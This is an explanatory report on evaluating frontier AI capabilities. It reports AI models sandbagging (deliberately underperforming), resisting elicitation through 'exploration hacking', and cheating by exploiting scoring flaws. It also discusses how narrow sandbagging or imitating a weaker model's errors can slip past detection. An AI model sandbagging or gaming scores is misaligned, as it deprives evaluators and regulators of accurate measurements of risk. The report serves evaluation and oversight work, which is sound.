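*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to recover suppressed performance without retraining. The researchers compared the activity of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, when the model was told to answer MMLU questions correctly and when it had an incentive to get them wrong. In all four models they tested, heads that normally worked in groups were less closely connected during sandbagging. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off random heads did on average, and lowered honest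 accuracy by at most 1.25 points. But the researchers controlled when each model was honest. An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging would have to assume that it answers honestly when told to, and that it would use the same heads to underperform unprompted.

### When fine-tuning removes underperformance

These results support an argument from Redwood Research. The evaluator divides the dangerous tasks into a training set and a test set, fine-tunes the model on the training set, and measures its score on the test set. That score is close to the best the model can do if three conditions hold: a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, underperforming in training lowers its reward, and training then finds and reinforces the better behaviour.

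With many tasks and a random split, a model that sandbags on the test tasks will almost certainly also sandbag on some of the training tasks. But evaluators may have only ten dangerous tasks to split evenly between the two sets. If the model sandbags on one of them, that task has an even chance of landing in the test set, where training can't correct the sandbagging directly. If it sandbags on three, the chance that all three land there is one in twelve. Evaluators sometimes make the two sets different on purpose, because training a model on the test task might teach it the skill. This makes it more likely that the model doesn't sandbag on any of the training tasks, which would leave no sandbagging for training to remove.

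Cedar sandbagged on most tasks, and a demonstration from almost any of them improved its results on the others. A demonstration on one science question raised its tic-tac-toe score to 100%. Oak sandbagged only on security puzzles, and demonstrations from other tasks didn't improve its score on the puzzles. Redwood Research expects sandbaggers to face this dilemma, because training is more likely to remove broad underperformance but narrow underperformance is easier to spot. The blue team found Oak's repeated failures to use its tools suspicious, but the honest reference model made similar mistakes.

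Whether a model loses reward for underperforming depends on who wrote or graded the answers. Human demonstrations can't push a model past what people can show it, and graders can't reward a good answer they mistake for a bad one. People can partly make up for this by spending a week on an action that takes the model five minutes. Even then, the human way of doing a task may not suit the model. In one set of research tasks that Redwood Research mentions, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training them to work like people might make them worse.

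Training can also fail to find the better behaviour even when the reward is correct. The locked maths models rarely produced a solution to reinforce. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can fail differently, because a model may recognise that somebody else wrote the demonstration, imitate it faithfully and still underperform when it has to write the whole answer itself. To prevent this, evaluators can mix human and model text irregularly within each demonstration. Taylor and colleagues add that copying another model's answers may disrupt how a reasoning model thinks through a problem.

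The argument is strongest for short tasks with clear answers, where evaluators can train the model on the same kind of task that they test. Most of the successful experiments used tasks like these. The argument is weakest for long, open-ended tasks such as research, because good demonstrations may not exist and a grader may not recognise the best answer. A very capable model could also hide the most ability on these tasks.

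Redwood Research says an evaluator can skip this training if there is good evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. It suggests checking whether the model can think of ways to sandbag, whether its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and whether it does better on easy problems than hard ones. Cedar would probably have passed the last check, because it imitated a real model whose mistakes followed an ordinary pattern.

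### How often models sandbag unprompted

Cedar, Oak and the password-locked models were built to underperform, so they provide no evidence of how often underperformance arises by itself. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models in controlled settings deliberately underperformed without being told to. That shows it can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary evaluations.

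*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of whether a model is disposed to sandbag. Before each data-analysis question, the model reads that the question is part of a dangerous-capability evaluation and that models scoring too high will undergo a procedure that significantly impairs their abilities. The researchers can compare its answers with those it gives to the same questions without this warning. They present a drop in performance as evidence of a disposition to sandbag, not as proof that the model sandbagged in any particular evaluation.

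Asking models directly whether they are sandbagging is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models that had not been trained to sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly confessed on three questions and Llama-3.1-8B on six, while three other models correctly denied it on all 11.

None of these experiments measures how often released models sandbag without prompting. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably couldn't do it undetectably without special training, but they say they can't give strong assurances. Their audit suggests that a rate would be hard to measure. Suppose an audit catches half of all sandbaggers and wrongly accuses 10% of honest models, a far smaller share than the blue team wrongly accused. If it flags 12 models out of 100, the same correction as for the probe gives a rate of (0.12 − 0.10) ÷ 0.40 = 5%. The standard error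 is about 8 percentage points, so the result would be compatible with no sandbagging and with a rate of 20%.

### A model that cheats

A model can also raise its score by cheating. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust, and the highest is more than 20 times the lowest.

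The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a skilled person 20 hours. It solves 35 legitimately, fails 40, and gets the other 25 marked as solved by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its success rate is 35% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 47% if those attempts are discarded. The model's time horizon is therefore shorter than 20 hours by the first count and longer than 20 hours by the second.

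A company that needs the work done should use 35%, because a cheated task leaves it with nothing useful. The model may have cheated on some tasks because they were beyond it and on others because cheating was quicker. Without further assumptions, the share it could have solved honestly could be anywhere from 35% to 60%. To narrow that range, the evaluator has to fix the scoring program, run the 25 tasks again, and read the new transcripts in case the model has found another way to cheat.

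## Reporting the estimate and setting a safety margin

The same 100 attempts can give a success rate of 35% or 60%, depending on how the evaluator counts cheating, so a score means little to readers who don't know how the evaluator arrived at it. The choice of configuration can matter even more. A developer that ran Qwen3.8-27B in all seven scaffolds could accurately report a score of either 25.9 or 65.1.

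### What a reader needs to know

Zhang and colleagues want every published score to come with a Harness Card, a form that describes the scaffold's computing environment and its limits, tools, context, retry and stopping rules, logs, output checks, and permissions. The card for their own most elaborate scaffold lists a limit of 50 steps of up to 120 seconds each, a context of at most 32,000 tokens, and three attempts at a failed tool call. Every card also has to state whether the model had network access, which would have alerted readers of SWE-bench Pro scores to the risk of copied solutions.

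Zhang and colleagues also ask evaluators who compare models to run at least two models in each of two scaffolds. They put the cost of their own larger grid, with three models and three scaffolds, at about $216, so expense is not a good reason to skip this step on coding tasks like theirs.

A card describes the configuration behind a score but omits the ones the evaluator tried and dropped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not be enough when somebody deliberately picks a favourable scaffold. AISI's elicitation checklist includes setting a suitable baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis and preventing data leaks. AISI's researchers also report the techniques that failed, partly so that colleagues don't repeat them. Outside readers also need that record to interpret a score. If 0.70 is the best score from three configurations, a few more tries may well beat it. If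 it is the best of 300, a few more random tries probably won't, but luck is more likely to have inflated it.

### A model report

A report on the running example could read as follows. The details that the example left open are invented.

The model's estimated average success rate on 200 fixed tasks is 0.40, with a margin of 0.096 at 95% confidence. The average is over 1,048,576 configurations, which combine four options for each of ten choices. The options include four public scaffolds but none that users write themselves. The evaluator had no data on use, so it gave every configuration equal weight. It drew 200 configurations at random, ran every task once in each with a limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt, and dropped none. None of the 200 scored above 0.70, and when the evaluator reran 20 of them, scores usually changed by less than 0.03. The average excludes eight other configurations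 used as a pilot. The estimate assumes that users use a listed configuration unchanged and do not search for a better one. To look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the evaluator trained the model on solutions to 50 similar tasks and retested it in 20 configurations, where its average rose from 0.41 to 0.43. The model could still be sandbagging in a way that this training does not remove.

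This evaluator may claim: "Averaged equally over the listed configurations, the model solves between 30% and 50% of these tasks, with 95% confidence."

The evaluator may not claim that the model can solve at most 70% of these tasks, because the sample almost certainly missed the best configuration, and up to 1.5% of the listed configurations may score above 0.70. The evaluator also may not claim that customers will succeed with about 40% of their requests, because customers don't use the listed configurations equally often and they bring their own tasks.

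METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025, is an example of such disclosure. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It tried two other scaffolds, and both seemed to do worse than its own. It found no signs of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning, but it calls this evidence weak. The report also lists what METR accepted without verification, including OpenAI's statements that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text before publication.

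### Sorting the failures

Failed attempts often show how much better a model could do with more work on the set-up. Under METR's elicitation guidelines, the evaluator improves the set-up on practice tasks until they have dealt with all the major causes of failure, or with the five biggest if new ones keep appearing. The evaluator then sorts the failures on the test tasks into three groups.

Spurious failures, such as refusing or giving up with most of the budget unused, have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. When the model's habits cause the failure, the mistake should recur in the same form, and an attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct it. The evaluator either fixes the problem and reruns these tasks or counts them as successes.

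Real failures have no obvious fix and remain failures.

The third group is trade-offs, where a fix would help on this task but might hurt performance on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less may lead to more mistakes elsewhere. The evaluator can treat these failures as spurious, or try to fix the cause on the practice tasks and accept any failures that remain in the test.

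Suppose a model solves 80 of 200 tasks, and the evaluator classifies 30 of the failures as spurious, 20 as trade-offs and 70 as real. The measured score is 0.40. It rises to 0.55 if spurious failures count as successes, and to 0.65 if trade-offs do too. Counting spurious failures as successes is quicker than rerunning those tasks but can give a higher score, because a model that receives its full instructions may still fail for a real reason. If 18 of the 30 spurious failures succeed when rerun, the score is 0.49.

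An evaluator who wants a low score could classify too many failures as real, so METR suggests that a third party check the classifications against the transcripts. An evaluator could also overestimate the model by excluding too many failures. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this procedure is highly biased because METR looked for faulty tasks only among the failures.

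### Acting below the feared score

Sorting failures cannot reveal improvements that nobody has thought of yet. To allow for them, an official can act at a measured score below the one they consider dangerous. The difference between the two scores is the safety margin. Suppose a model that solved 80% of the tasks would be dangerous. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the official restricts the model once its best measured score reaches 60%. If the best of the 200 configurations scored 70%, the official would restrict the model.

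One way to set the margin is to look at how much people have improved scores without changing the model. The table shows five cases that Zhang and colleagues collected. Terminal-Bench is a test of command-line work, and Vercel is a software company that cut its agent's tools from 15 to two.

| Model and test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7 | 77.0 | 7.3 |
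| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9 | 55.4 | 9.5 |
| Unnamed model, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8 | 66.5 | 13.7 |
| Grok 4, SWE-bench Verified | 58.6 | 72–75 | 13–16 |
| Unnamed model, Vercel's own tasks | 80 | 100 | 20 |

The largest gain is 20 points, which gives the margin of 0.20. If the next gain comes from the same process as these five, each of the six is equally likely to be the largest, so there is a one in six chance that the next gain exceeds the margin. To lower that chance to 5%, the evaluator would need to set the margin at the largest of 19 past gains. The margin also depends heavily on which cases count as comparable, and would be about 0.16 without Vercel's.

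The next gain may well come from a different process than the 19 past gains did. People tend to publish the changes that worked, and some of the past gains started from weak set-ups. Liu and Han found little difference between mature scaffolds, so a margin of 0.20 may be too large for an evaluator who already uses a good one. But GPT-4 Turbo's gain in Project Naptime's scaffold was more than three times that margin. A single new technique can also help many models at once, so the past gains may not be independent.

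A developer can build a more relevant record from its own earlier models by noting each model's best score at release and the best score anyone had reached six months later. A large margin will still lead the official to restrict some models that would never have reached 0.80. How many such mistakes are acceptable depends on how bad the feared harm is, which test scores can't measure.

METR used a different kind of margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to cover models that OpenAI might build over the following six months. It estimated how fast time horizons had been growing and started its projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI already had similar models in private. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, five times the measured value. METR judged that models with horizons below 20 hours would be unlikely to cause the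 catastrophes it was assessing. It said a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing could break the trend.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to say whether this margin was large enough. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, made two months after the projection ended, are above or below the projected figure depending on how METR counts cheating.

### What the EU's Code asks for

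Developers of the most advanced AI models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice published by the European Commission. Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must test with scaffolds and tools like those they expect the model to have in use.

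The chapter also calls for evaluation teams to have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Signatories must tell the Commission's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The wording leaves developers a lot of freedom. They write their own risk scenarios, so a developer whose scenarios include only lone amateurs needs to match only what those amateurs could do. And a team that matches its opponents by making the same number of random tries has only an even chance of finding the highest score. The chapter sets no minimum number of configurations, tokens or reruns. It requires an "appropriate" safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been, but doesn't specify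 how large the margin must be.

Some of this vagueness is sensible. A rule that fixed the budget at 5 million tokens would already be out of date, since AISI has seen models keep improving up to 100 million. But a duty to list every set-up the developer tried wouldn't become outdated in the same way. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that developers don't have to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing, and proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

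The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other set, sent to more than 30 companies, asked about copyright and training data.

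The Commission is also preparing to test models itself. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure test environments, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get much the same access as a developer's employees. One question for the workshop is whether these evaluators may publish what access the developer refused them. None of these accounts describes a standard for how much elicitation is enough.

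### What developers disclose

Developers describe their tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared what eight developers reported about the techniques in Appendix 3.2. The table summarises its findings for one 2025 model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

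| Technique | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets or repeated attempts | Flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts in a virology test | 12 attempts in cyber tests | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests |
| Scaffolds | Cyber | Used, but tests not specified | Cyber, AI research, deception |
| Tools | Cyber, CBRN | Cyber | Cyber |
| Prompt engineering | CBRN | Used, but tests not specified | Cyber, CBRN |
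| Version trained without refusals | CBRN | Used, but tests not specified | Not listed |

OpenAI's disclosures are the hardest to interpret because readers of the GPT-5 card can't tell which tests used the version without refusals. A low score on a CBRN test is much less reassuring if the model was refusing to answer. Anthropic also reported rewriting its CBRN prompts after analysing failures. For the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), the institute found no mention of elicitation.

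The comparison shows which techniques each company reported, but not how many set-ups the company tried or how much each technique raised the score. "Prompt engineering" could mean an afternoon or several months of work. All three companies have since released newer models.

### When an estimate expires

An estimate can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a fifth scaffold appears after the running example's 200 tests and soon accounts for 20% of all use. The old results still describe the other 80%. As with unrecorded use, the overall average could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.52, ignoring sampling error, until somebody tests the new scaffold. The evaluator can keep the old results and draw 50 configurations that include the new scaffold, for $2,500. If these average 0.65, the overall average is 0.45.

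New tools and larger token limits have the same effect when they add options to the list. Statements about high scores are easier to overturn, because a single configuration with the new scaffold could score above 0.70. If the developer retrains the model, every score may change, and the evaluator needs a new sample.

The European Commission's Code asks signatories to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. They must update their report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the case has been seriously weakened, for example by further training, new tools or more computing at inference. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For changes that others make, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time".

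Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They may skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources such as tools have not changed. People could disagree about whether an update is required when an outsider publishes a better scaffold for the same model.

Between updates, a developer could check for this each month by running the most promising new scaffold and the previous best configuration on the same 200 tasks, for about $100. If 13% of outcomes flip between reruns, a difference of more than 0.05 is unlikely to be noise and would justify a fuller retest.
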